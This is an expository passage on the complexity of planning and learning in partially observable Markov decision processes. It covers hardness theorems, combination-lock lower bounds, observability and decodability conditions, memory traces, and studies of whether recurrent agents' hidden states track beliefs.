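*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves the basic result, that planning is in P when the agent sees the state and PSPACE-complete when it does not. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) collects related results and adds new ones on approximation. Strictly, the classes apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether any policy earns more than a given reward. In all but the last row of the table,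 the number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of latent states.

| Planning problem, with the model known | Result |
|---|---|
| Best policy when the agent sees the state | in P |
| Best policy using the full history | PSPACE-complete |
| Best policy using only the current observation | NP-complete |
| Best policy when there are no observations | NP-complete |
| Value of the best full-history policy, to within a fixed percentage | no polynomial-time method unless P = PSPACE |
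| Current-observation policy within a fixed percentage of the best one | no polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
| Whether any policy reaches a given reward, with no limit on steps | undecidable: no algorithm always answers correctly |

The case without observations shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of clauses, each listing three conditions such as "x is true" or "y is false", at least one of which must hold. 3SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any choice of values satisfies every clause. In the matching POMDP, the environment picks one clause at random and never reveals it. The agent sets the variables one at a time and earns a reward if that clause holds, so it can be sure of the reward only if its choices satisfy every clause. A fast planner for such POMDPs would therefore solve 3SAT. For the PSPACE result on approximation, Lusena and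 colleagues use a game in which the agent and a random process take turns setting the variables, so a good policy needs a response to every possible random outcome.

Lusena and colleagues credit the result for current-observation policies to Littman (1994) and to Mundhenk and others (2000). It uses a different game, in which the agent works through the clauses in order and sees only the name of the variable it has to set. Without memory, the agent must give a variable the same value every time, so it earns the reward only if one set of values satisfies the whole formula. An agent with memory could win easily by setting x to true in one clause and to false in the next, so part of the difficulty comes from forbidding memory.

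Restricting the policy in other ways does not make the search easy either. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that finding the best randomised controller is NP-hard, even for a controller that ignores its observations. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with short descriptions, which are closer to a neural network with a fixed number of parameters. Finding the best of these is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

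Settling for a merely decent policy does not make planning easier in the worst case. Suppose a planner guaranteed an agent without memory at least 1% of the best possible reward. Lusena and colleagues' argument changes the game's rewards to 1 for failure and 200 for success. If the formula has a solution, the planner's policy must earn at least 2, and since the only possible rewards are 1 and 200, it must earn 200. A planner with this weak guarantee would therefore solve 3SAT exactly. They also show that finding a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP. Limiting the absolute error instead is no easier. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) state in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that approximating the best value to within a fixed amount is PSPACE-hard even when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

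### The two curses

The curse of history, the exponential growth in the number of histories, is one of two features of POMDPs that make the obvious planning methods slow. The number of plans grows even faster, because a plan must include an action for every series of observations that might occur. With three actions and two observations, a three-step plan contains seven choices, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans. A five-step plan contains 31 choices, so there are about 600 trillion.

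Planning on a grid of beliefs avoids listing histories but runs into the curse of dimensionality, because every extra latent state adds a dimension to the space the grid must cover. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs over two states, 92,378 over ten, and about 14 trillion over the 89 states of Kaelbling and colleagues' robot problem. Even that last grid is too coarse to represent a robot that is equally likely to be in any state, because each state then has a probability of about 0.011, which rounds to zero.

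Which curse applies depends partly on the planning method. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, distinguish between covering the whole belief space, which takes a number of points exponential in its dimension, and following every history from the starting belief, which takes a number exponential in the length of the plan. Often neither is necessary. In the two-state example, ten readings can form 1,024 different sequences but lead to only 11 different beliefs. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports good performance from planning on a small set of beliefs, sometimes fewer than the number of latent states. The curses explain why simple methods are slow, but only the hardness theorems rule out better ones, and they apply only to methods that must work on every POMDP.

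### A lock that gives no clues

Learning can be hard even where planning is trivial. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a combination lock. Suppose the lock takes 30 steps, with two possible actions at each. The latent state starts as "good". At each step, one action keeps it good, while the other makes it bad for the rest of the episode. The agent always sees the same observation, whatever the latent state. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if the state is still good and 0 otherwise.

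There are 2³⁰ sequences of actions, or about 1.07 billion, and only one opens the lock. A failed episode rules out only one sequence. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 537 million episodes on average, and an agent that acts at random needs about 1.07 billion. Ten more steps would make both numbers about a thousand times larger.

A cleverer algorithm cannot do better. Until the first success, every episode looks the same apart from the agent's own actions, so the algorithm does no better than one that tries sequences from a list written in advance. If the combination is random, a list of a million sequences has less than one chance in a thousand of containing it. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, would do badly. Every reward is zero until the first success, so the critic soon predicts zero everywhere. The advantages are then zero too, leaving PPO with no information about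 how to change the policy.

The lock would be easy if the agent could see whether the state was good or bad. It would notice a wrong action at once and, since there are only two actions, would then know the right one. It would open the lock after at most 30 failures. A planner given the model could read the combination directly from it. The policy is a list of 30 actions, which a network that counts steps could store. All of the difficulty comes from lack of information, so the result holds whether or not P equals NP, and an infinitely fast computer would not help.

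Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved the general version. With K actions and H steps, there are POMDPs in which any algorithm needs on the order of Kᴴ/ε² episodes to find, with reasonable confidence, a policy within ε of the best. These POMDPs have only 2H latent states and deterministic transitions. The factor of 1/ε² appears because detecting a difference of size ε between noisy averages usually takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

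The bound holds even if the algorithm starts with a list of candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. In ordinary supervised learning, such a list would help a great deal, because the number of examples needed to choose from it grows only with the natural logarithm of its length (about 21 for a billion candidates). In the POMDPs that Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct, the number of episodes needed grows with the length itself. A network's ability to represent the right value function therefore doesn't help until the agent finds the data that identify that function.

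Locks can remain difficult even when the agent gets some information along the way. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) modifies the lock so that observations reveal a little about the latent state, and proves that the agent needs more experience as they reveal less. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests a learning algorithm on a "diabolical" lock with ten actions and 100 steps. The observations in this lock are detailed, but small intermediate rewards steer the agent towards wrong actions, and random search has about one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of finding the best reward.

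### Four questions about a trained agent

Hardness results are easy to misapply because different results concern different obstacles. A full theory of trained agents has to answer four questions: whether the network can represent a good policy, whether the agent's exploration gathers the data it needs, whether gradient descent finds the policy, and whether the policy still works in new situations. A good answer to one implies little about the others.

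Alongside their main theorem, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved a result that bears on representation. For POMDPs in general, an optimal policy most likely cannot run with polynomial time and memory at each step, even after unlimited computation in advance. Training is computation in advance, and a trained network acts with limited time and memory, so for some POMDPs it is likely that no amount of training would produce an optimal network of practical size. Golowich and colleagues extend the result to approximately optimal policies, under a stronger assumption about complexity classes. By contrast, a tiny network can represent the solution to the lock.

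The lock is purely an exploration problem. AlphaStar's dependence on human games looks like a milder case of the same problem. Those games helped it much as knowing the first 20 digits of the combination would help someone open the lock.

Gradient descent can fail even when the agent has all the information it needs. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) presents a planning algorithm that improves a memoryless policy one time step at a time. The algorithm is given the model, so it doesn't need to explore, and no update makes the policy worse. But it stops at a local optimum, where no change to a single step would help, and which optimum it reaches depends on the order of the updates. Gradient descent adjusts all the policy's parameters at once but can get stuck in a similar way. Baisero's task with the priest has such a local optimum, because making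 the detour and remembering the answer each help only if the agent already does the other.

These theorems apply only to a policy's performance in the POMDP where the agent learned it, not to new situations. An agent that has memorised one lock's combination would fail at the next lock. A researcher can treat a whole family of environments as one large POMDP by making the choice of environment part of the latent state. This covers new members of the family only if they come from the same distribution as the training environments.

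Keeping the questions separate also helps to diagnose failures. When Ni and colleagues replaced TD3 with SAC on the simulated four-legged robot, the score rose sharply with the same kind of network. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one TD3 had found. Either exploration or gradient descent had failed, but the comparison does not show which, because SAC also explores differently.

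### Doing well and being near-optimal

The success of trained agents does not contradict these worst-case theorems, which rule out a method that works on every POMDP but do not show how hard any particular one is. Lusena and colleagues state this limit and add that fast algorithms come close to the optimum in many cases. Some of the hard cases are also very unlike the tasks that people care about. Golowich and colleagues point out that in the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's constructions, which proves NP-hardness, the agent gets no observations of the latent state. Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so they do not settle whether a network can learn a single problem of fixed size, such as the version of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played.

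Theorists and experimenters also judge agents by different standards. Theorists call a policy near-optimal if its expected reward is at least V* − ε, where V* is the expected reward of the best possible policy and ε is a small number. Experimenters compare agents with people or with other agents, usually because nobody knows V*. An agent can beat all its rivals even if its expected reward is far below V*.

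How close OpenAI Five came to optimal play depends on the opponent. It won almost all of its public games, so it was very close to optimal against those opponents, but nobody knows how close it would have been against the strongest possible opponent.

The best agent that can see the latent state sets an upper limit on V*, but the limit can be far too high to use as an estimate. In the two-state example, an agent that sees the state earns 10 at every step. An agent that has to take readings does best by waiting for a lead of two. This takes about 2.7 readings on average, each with a reward of −1, and committing then earns about 6.7 in expectation. The agent therefore averages about 1.1 per step. No policy that relies on the readings can do better, although 1.1 looks like a failure next to 10.

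For smaller problems with a known model, planners can bound how far a policy is from optimal. Smith and Simmons's algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on V* and narrows the gap as it runs, so its user knows how much reward a policy might be missing. Comparisons with the true optimum are rare for larger problems. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite one by Cohen and Parmentier (2023), whose memoryless policies came within 20% of the optimum on 60% of a large set of benchmark POMDPs. Worst-case theory gave no reason to expect even that much, because finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard and memoryless policies can be arbitrarily bad.

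## The view that real tasks are easier than the worst case

One explanation for the success of recurrent agents is that their tasks are much easier than the POMDPs in the hardness proofs. In the lock, the agent learns nothing about the latent state while it can still act on it. Few real tasks are like that. People build cameras, thermometers and blood tests because they are informative. Golowich and colleagues point out that engineers who cannot change how a system behaves can often still add better sensors.

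Trained agents seem to need little memory, which also fits this explanation. Four screens seem to be enough for Atari games, and Ni and colleagues' walking robot did better with very short training sequences. If the last few observations nearly determine the latent state, the astronomical number of long histories hardly matters.

The case is strong because theorists have turned "informative" into quantitative conditions and proved that the exponential requirements disappear when these conditions hold. Some results concern the number of episodes an agent needs to learn, and others the computing time needed to plan with a known model.

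### Fewer episodes when observations are revealing

The matrix K contains the observation probabilities, with one column for each latent state and one row for each observation. If p is a distribution over latent states, Kp is the resulting distribution over observations. For the 85% sensor in the two-state example, the columns of K are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85).

Liu and colleagues call a POMDP α-weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of K is at least α at every step. When there are at least as many observations as latent states, this value is the smallest factor by which K can multiply the length of a vector. It is 0.7 for the sensor and 0 for the lock, because the lock's K has two identical columns.

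A positive α means that two mixtures of latent states with no state in common always produce different distributions of observations. α can be zero even if every pair of individual states produces different distributions. Suppose state 1 produces observation a or b with equal probability, state 2 produces c or d, state 3 produces a or c, and state 4 produces b or d. No two states have the same distribution, but an even mixture of 1 and 2 produces all four observations equally often, and so does an even mixture of 3 and 4. If the environment keeps switching at random between the two states in one of these pairs, the agent can never tell which pair it is in. Golowich and colleagues use a similar arrangement of states to show that planning can still take exponential time when only individual states are required to have different distributions.

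Liu and colleagues' algorithm for weakly revealing POMDPs, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, keeps every weakly revealing model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. From these it picks the model whose best policy has the highest predicted reward, and runs that policy. If the policy earns about what was predicted, it is a good policy, and otherwise the new data are evidence against the model. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best policy is at most 1/ε² times a polynomial in the episode length, 1/α, and the numbers of latent states, actions and observations.

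Some dependence on α is unavoidable, because a barely revealing POMDP, one with small α, is nearly a combination lock. Before *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* appeared in 2023, the best lower bound on the number of episodes needed grew as 1/α and the best upper bound as 1/α².

The condition as stated excludes many ordinary tasks. If a robot's sensors show positions but not velocities, two latent states that differ only in velocity have identical columns in K, so α is 0. The two-state example also fails the condition if committing brings no reading, because the agent then gets no information about the new state. Liu and colleagues cover such cases with an m-step version of the condition, which uses the distribution of the next m observations under each possible sequence of actions. Two positions in a row reveal a velocity, and an agent that has just committed can take a reading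 at the next step, so m = 2 is enough in both cases.

The number of episodes then grows polynomially in Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions, and Liu and colleagues prove that some problems need on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹ episodes. With three actions, Aᵐ is 9 for m = 2 and about 3.5 billion for m = 20. The m-step version is therefore useful only if the observations reveal the latent state within a few steps.

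### From informative observations to short windows

Liu and colleagues' algorithm reduces the number of episodes needed, but not the computation. In every round it must find the best policy for every model it has kept, and a simple implementation takes time exponential in about H(S²A + SO), where H is the number of steps, S the number of latent states, A the number of actions and O the number of observations. For ten steps of the two-state example, the exponent is already about 160.

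Golowich and colleagues worked on the computation, assuming a known model. They use the observability condition, which requires a number γ > 0 such that

‖Kp − Kq‖₁ ≥ γ‖p − q‖₁

for every pair of beliefs p and q. The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. So beliefs that differ by some amount must lead to predictions about the next observation that differ by at least γ times that amount.

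For the sensor, suppose belief p assigns probability x to state A and belief q assigns it probability y. The beliefs differ by |x − y| in each entry, or 2|x − y| in total. The probability of an "A" reading is 0.85x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.15 + 0.7x under p, and 0.15 + 0.7y under q. The predictions therefore differ by 0.7|x − y| in each entry, or 1.4|x − y| in total. The ratio is always 0.7, so γ = 0.7. γ ranges from 0 for a useless sensor to 1 for a perfect one.

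Observability leads to filter stability, meaning that the starting belief matters less as observations accumulate. Suppose one agent correctly believes that A has probability 0.9, while another has lost its memory and starts from 0.5. If both see an "A" reading, their beliefs rise to 0.98 and 0.85, and the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13. A "B" reading lowers them to 0.61 and 0.15, which widens the gap to 0.46. But "A" comes up 78% of the time, so on average one reading halves the gap, to 0.20.

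The general proof measures the gap between the two beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over latent states of b(s) ln(b(s)/b′(s)), where b is the correct belief and b′ is the other one. A transition cannot increase this divergence, because the same transition probabilities apply to both beliefs. An observation reduces it, on average, by the divergence between the two predictions Kb and Kb′. Under observability, these predictions differ whenever the beliefs do, so each observation reduces the divergence on average as long as the beliefs differ.

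This simple argument gives only slow convergence, because the guaranteed reduction can be as small as the square of a small divergence. Golowich and colleagues get an exponential rate by tracking the square root of the divergence instead. They show that if an observation barely lowers the average divergence, then either the two beliefs are already far enough apart for a better bound, or the divergence varies a lot across possible observations, which lowers the average of its square root. They refine this argument to prove that the expected gap falls below ε after on the order of log(S/ε)/γ⁴ steps, for any transitions and any policy.

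A planner can then ignore old history. It treats all latent states as equally likely at the start of a window of L steps and runs the Bayes update through the window. The resulting belief is close to the true one on average. Working backwards from the last step, the planner finds the best action for each of the (OA)ᴸ possible windows. Errors accumulate over the episode, so each belief has to be accurate to about ε/(2H²), but this is cheap because L grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. The total time is about

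H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for some constant C. This is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, a cubic algorithm takes 10⁹ steps, one that takes n to the power log₂ n takes about 10³⁰, and one that takes 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰¹.

Observability cannot make planning possible in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, meaning that solving 3SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. Golowich and colleagues build a POMDP from a 3SAT formula, with a sensor that shows the whole latent state with probability γ and a random state otherwise. In each round, the environment secretly picks a clause, and the agent sets the variables a block at a time. With 100 variables and γ = 0.25, the agent sets 5 variables at each of 20 steps.

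An agent that learns the clause early can easily satisfy it. But in about one in 315 rounds, the sensor never shows the true state, and the agent has to choose values without knowing the clause. If no assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent will probably fail at least one of these rounds, because the POMDP has so many. A planner much faster than quasipolynomial would therefore solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. The lower bound has the same logarithm in the exponent as the planner's running time, but with 1/γ instead of 1/γ⁴.

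### Planning when old history still matters

Observability has two drawbacks. It requires at least as many observations as latent states, and Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard. They propose decodability instead. Imagine guessing the latent state from a single observation y, using a rule D that may be random. The POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule is right with probability at least ρ whatever the latent state is:

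Σ_y K(y | s) D(s | y) ≥ ρ for every s

For the sensor, the best rule is to guess the state it shows, so ρ = 0.85. In general, finding the best rule is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time.

Guessing uniformly at random gives ρ = 1/S in any POMDP, so the condition is useful only when ρ stays well above 1/S as problems grow, as when each observation is compatible with only a few latent states. In a maze with thousands of cells, where cells look alike in groups of at most four, guessing among the matching cells gives ρ of at least 0.25. The maze has γ = 0, because cells that look alike have identical columns in K. Dobson and colleagues also prove that every γ-observable POMDP is decodable with ρ of at least γ²/9, so decodability is strictly weaker than γ-observability.

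Their proof is based on the time of the last correct guess. A planner that knew it had guessed correctly at some step could forget everything earlier, start from certainty and run the Bayes update from there. It never knows which guesses were correct, but once L is several times 1/ρ, it is very unlikely that all of the last L guesses were wrong. So the planner stores the last L steps and a list of weights w_q, where w_q is the probability that the last correct guess was q steps ago. The belief is then an average:

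b(s) = Σ_q w_q φ_q(s)

Here φ_q is the belief the planner would hold if the last correct guess had been q steps ago, and it depends only on what has happened since then. Older history affects the belief only through the weights, which the planner updates by Bayes' rule. The planner rounds the weights to a grid and works backwards from the last step, as before.

A guess may be easier in some latent states than in others, so a correct guess would itself be evidence about the state. Dobson and colleagues avoid this by counting only some of the correct guesses, chosen so that the chance of a counted one is exactly ρ/2 in every state. The chance of going L steps without one is then (1 − ρ/2)ᴸ, and L = (2/ρ) ln(4H²/ε) is long enough. For the sensor, with 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted total loss of 1, L is 25. The running time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ, and it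 cannot be much better in general because Golowich and colleagues' hard POMDPs are also decodable.

This proof doesn't assume that the belief forgets quickly, and in some cases the belief forgets slowly. In one of Dobson and colleagues' examples, the latent state moves at random within one of two equally large groups and never leaves it. Half of the observations narrow the state to two possibilities, one from each group. The other half indicate the group, but they are right only 50.25% of the time when each group has 10,000 states. Guessing one of the two possible states gives ρ of at least 0.25 however large the groups are. But an agent that starts out unsure of the group needs a number of steps proportional to the number of states to become confident, so a short window isn't enough.

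Decodability makes planning, but not learning, tractable. The combination lock has only two latent states at each step, so guessing the state by coin flip is right half the time and ρ = 0.5, but this does not help an agent find the combination.

| Condition | 85% sensor | Lock | What it makes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly revealing (α) | 0.7 | 0 | learning, counted in episodes |
| Observability (γ) | 0.7 | 0 | planning with a short window |
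| Decodability (ρ) | 0.85 | 0.5 | planning, even when old history matters |

### When a running average beats a window

The T-maze, a common test of memory, shows how a short window can fail in a simple task. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a signal shows whether the reward will be up or down at the far end. It has to walk to the far end and turn toward the reward. If the agent can see how far it has walked, each observation is compatible with only two latent states, so ρ is 0.5. But if the window doesn't reach back to the signal, the agent has to guess which way to turn, with a 50% chance of being right.

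Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a memory that can cope with this task. A memory trace is a running average of past observations,

zₜ = λzₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₜ

where yₜ is a vector with a 1 in the place of the current observation and 0 everywhere else. It is a linear recurrent memory in which a person, not training, chooses λ.

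If λ is a fraction between 0 and 1, two different finite histories never produce exactly the same trace, so in principle a trace can lose nothing. But the traces can be hard to tell apart. With λ = 0.5, the two possible signals in the T-maze leave traces only 0.0000007 apart after 20 steps, and a learner would have to react sharply to that difference. With λ = 0.95, they are 0.025 apart, which is much easier to learn from.

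Eberhard and colleagues compare the two kinds of memory by how many different value functions a learner has to choose between, since choosing from a larger set takes more data. For traces, they count only functions that don't change too sharply. In a T-maze with a corridor of length k and four possible observations, the logarithm of this number grows at least as fast as 4ᵏ for windows and at most as fast as k³ for traces. At k = 20, these bounds are about 10¹² and 8,000, ignoring constants. They also prove that, by this measure, traces with λ below ½ are as efficient as windows in every environment. The proofs cover predicting the rewards of a fixed policy from recorded data, not finding a good policy.

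They also trained PPO agents on the T-maze with 50 random seeds. Some agents received a window exactly as long as the corridor, and others received the current observation and a trace with λ = (k − 1)/k. The agents with traces did better when the corridor was long. The window contained the signal, but processing it required a very large network that was hard to train.

Running averages also help when each observation is unreliable and the latent state changes slowly. In another experiment, a point moves at random along a line of 1,001 positions. The learner sees only which of 11 sections the point is in, and half the time it sees a random section instead. A table of all windows of five observations has 11⁵ = 161,051 entries, while a linear function of the trace has 11 weights. The traces predicted future reward much more accurately than the windows did.

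A fixed running average would work poorly if the corridor sometimes showed the "up" or "down" signal at random. These false signals would outweigh the true one, which has a weight of only about 0.018 after 20 steps. A gated network could store the first signal and ignore the rest.

### Do the conditions hold where agents succeed?

The flickering version of Pong supports the view well. The task is not observable in the one-step sense because one screen doesn't show the ball's velocity, but two visible screens are usually enough to infer it. Each screen is blank with probability one half, so the chance of seeing fewer than two of the last ten is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. A window of ten screens therefore nearly determines the latent state, which explains why Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent agent had no systematic advantage over an agent that received ten screens at once. Robot tasks with hidden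 velocities are similar.

Other successes do not meet these conditions. In Dota 2, enemy heroes can stay out of sight for minutes, and a single observation is compatible with an enormous number of arrangements on the hidden part of the map, so γ is zero and ρ is tiny. An m-step condition could hold only with a very large m, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with m. The same is true of StarCraft II. These theorems therefore do not explain why OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the most impressive recurrent agents described so far, succeed.

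Conditions can also fail in much simpler environments. Eberhard and colleagues write that observability assumptions are "often violated", and give their noisy random walk as an example, because it has many more latent states than observations. Decodability hardly helps there, because the learner sees the true section about 55% of the time and each section contains 91 positions, so the best possible ρ is about 0.006. With that ρ, the formula for L gives a window of several thousand steps, longer than the 1,000-step episode. A running average with 11 weights still predicted well, but that task involved no choice of actions.

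The papers that introduce these conditions do not measure α, γ or ρ in any task where people have trained recurrent agents. Measuring them would be difficult. For example, the linear programme for ρ needs a complete table of observation probabilities, which nobody could write down for a game whose observations consist of 16,000 numbers. Researchers have tested a stronger property, perfect decodability, in simulated locomotion, as discussed in the section on extra information during training.

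Defenders of the view can reply that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The conditions require the observations to distinguish every difference between latent states, including differences that never affect the reward. An agent playing Dota 2 doesn't need to know exactly where every hidden unit is, and a coarser description of the game might have a much larger ρ. Golowich and colleagues call observability "just a first step" towards finding reasonable assumptions. This reply is plausible, but it changes the claim. Unless someone can define the coarser description and show that it satisfies one of the conditions, the theorems don't support the view in the cases that most need explaining.

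### How large the guarantees are

Even where the conditions hold, the proved bounds can be far too large to use. For the 85% sensor, one of Golowich and colleagues' two arguments requires a window of about 780,000 readings to guarantee an expected gap of at most 0.034 between the true and approximate beliefs, measured by ‖·‖₁. A direct calculation shows that eight readings are enough when the latent state is fixed and known at the start. The window required by their other argument grows more slowly as the required accuracy increases, but its constant is even larger. That argument multiplies the bound on the gap by 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ at each step, so for this sensor the bound takes about three trillion steps to halve.

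Dobson and colleagues' planner uses a window of only 25 steps for the same sensor in a 100-step problem, but it has to plan for every combination of window and weights. With three actions there are about 10²⁶ windows, and the grid of weights has up to about 10¹⁴⁰ points for each window. The 100-step problem has only about 10⁷⁷ histories, so at this size the planner would be much slower than brute force. Planning on a simple grid of beliefs would be far faster than either.

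These numbers are evidence against using the proofs to predict running time, but weaker evidence against the view that real tasks are easier than the worst case. Theorists choose constants for convenience because they care about how running time grows. The gap between 780,000 readings and eight suggests that tasks can be much easier than the guarantees imply. An engineer who tries several window lengths and keeps the best one doesn't need the proof's constants or even the value of γ.

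The results about memory are more encouraging. Suppose the number of steps and the numbers of latent states, actions and observations are all at most N. Dobson and colleagues note that, for fixed ρ or γ, both their planner and Golowich and colleagues' planner need only on the order of (log N)² bits of memory while acting. For N equal to one million, (log₂ N)² is about 400. The constant in front may be large, and the table that turns this memory into actions is much bigger. But without such conditions, a good policy may have no short description. The memory bound is the most useful part of the theorems for explaining trained agents, because it applies however the agent finds its policy.

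### Whether the algorithms are the same

Most of the algorithms in these proofs work very differently from a recurrent agent. Liu and colleagues' method searches through whole models of the world, and the quasipolynomial planners start with a correct model.

*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) analyses the closest match among them, a version of Q-learning that treats the last few observations and actions as the current situation. Q-learning estimates the future reward for each combination of situation and action. After every step, it updates the estimate using the reward received and the best estimate for the next situation. The usual convergence proof doesn't apply here, because the window leaves out part of what determines the next observation. Kara and Yüksel prove that the estimates still converge, and that the resulting policy is nearly optimal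 if the filter is stable. If the effect of the filter's starting belief fades exponentially fast, the loss in performance shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

This is roughly DQN with frame stacking, but with a table instead of the neural network. The agent needs no model. The stability can come from the transitions as well as the observations, because a latent state that keeps changing at random makes old evidence irrelevant. The result depends on Kara and Yüksel's assumption that exploration keeps the latent state moving through its possible values in a regular long-run pattern. Later work replaces the table with a neural network, and the extent of those proofs is covered in the section on learning guarantees.

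The view is weakest on exploration. Suppose the 30-step lock showed the agent at every step whether the state was good or bad. Then α, γ and ρ would all be 1. Liu and colleagues' algorithm would search for actions that keep the state good, because models in which such actions lead to a reward would still be consistent with the data. PPO would do no better than before, because it would get no more reward in the good state than in the bad one until it happened to open the lock.

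The defenders' best answer is that practical tasks are also easier in other ways. OpenAI Five received frequent extra rewards, AlphaStar started by learning from human games, and in many robot tasks a slightly better movement immediately earns a slightly higher reward. In such tasks an agent can learn from ordinary variation in its own behaviour, without a systematic search. This is probably true, but it concerns rewards and starting points, which none of the three conditions measures.

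## The view that the network learns to track a belief

If real tasks are easier than the worst case, a small memory can be enough for them, but this doesn't explain what a network stores in that memory. One view is that training leads the hidden state to track the belief, which in theory is the summary of the past an agent should keep. Recurrent agents would then succeed because they learn this summary on their own.

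One argument for this view is that the critic has to estimate future reward from the hidden state, and the best achievable future reward depends on the history only through the belief. If the hidden state merges two histories with different expected rewards, the critic makes errors, and training pushes the network to separate them. The hidden state also has to keep information needed at later steps. In the T-maze, the expected reward at the start of the corridor is the same for both signals, but a network that forgets the signal will make errors at the junction. The recurrent update also resembles the Bayes update of the belief, because both use the same inputs.

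But this argument shows only that reward favours keeping enough information. A network can keep apart histories that lead to the same belief without losing reward, and it gains nothing from distinguishing beliefs that call for the same behaviour now and later. In the two-state example, the best policy needs only a counter from −2 to 2. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely trained networks track the belief.

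### Measuring the belief in a hidden state

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied tasks where they could compute or closely approximate the belief. They trained recurrent networks with Hausknecht and Stone's method, which estimates the future reward of each action. They compared five gated memories: the LSTM, the GRU and three less common designs.

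Three of the five tasks are T-mazes. The agent sees the same observation everywhere between the signal and the junction, so it can keep track of its position only by counting steps. The corridor is 50 steps long in one maze and 100 in another. In the third maze it is also 50 steps long, but each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.3. In the other two tasks, called Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a landscape towards a summit and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. The harder version also hides which way the agent is facing.

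At intervals during training, Lambrechts and colleagues ran the agent's histories through both the network and a Bayes filter that had the true model. They then estimated the mutual information between the hidden state z and the belief b:

I(z; b) = Σ p(z, b) log₂ [p(z, b) / (p(z) p(b))]

This is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the belief, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum.

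Nobody can compute this sum directly for a hidden state of many numbers, so they trained a separate network F to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair is a hidden state and a belief from the same moment, and a shuffled pair takes them from different moments. The average of F over real pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(F) over shuffled pairs, is never more than the true mutual information. Training F to maximize this difference gives a lower bound. In the Mountain Hike, where latent states are continuous, F received a set of states sampled from the belief.

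Information about the belief rose during training in all five tasks, and networks with more of it tended to earn more.

| Task | Linear correlation of information with return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

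The 50-step T-maze has 51 positions and two possible signals, which give 102 latent states before the end. An agent that remembers everything always knows which latent state it is in, so a network's hidden state can carry at most log₂ 102, or about 6.67, bits of information about the belief. The best networks' hidden states carried about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

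An agent can act perfectly in this task with one bit, not 5, by walking right until it sees the junction and then turning according to the signal. The other 5.67 bits describe its position. A network that stored only its position would exceed 5 bits and still take the wrong turn half the time. The networks probably tracked position because they had to estimate value. With a discount factor of 0.98, the reward of 4 is worth about 1.46 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction, so accurate estimates require knowing the distance. This supports the idea that estimating value leads a network to store more of the belief than acting requires.

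The correlations alone are weak evidence, because return and information about the belief both rise during training and would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A better agent also visits different places, which changes how much there is to know about the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues addressed the second problem by measuring the GRU on histories generated with several fixed levels of randomness in the actions, including completely random actions. Information about the belief still rose during training, although it was lower when actions were more random. The increase therefore came at least partly from changes in the network.

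Their most informative experiment added variables that have no effect on the reward. Each one drifts at random, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it at every step. Information about these irrelevant variables generally fell during training, while information about the relevant ones rose. A network that simply stored as much as possible would have kept track of the irrelevant variables too. Some of the fall could come from shorter episodes, because a variable that drifts for 50 steps spreads out less than one that drifts for 150. But for the GRU in the T-maze, the fall continued long after the agent had reached the best policy, when episodes were no longer getting shorter.

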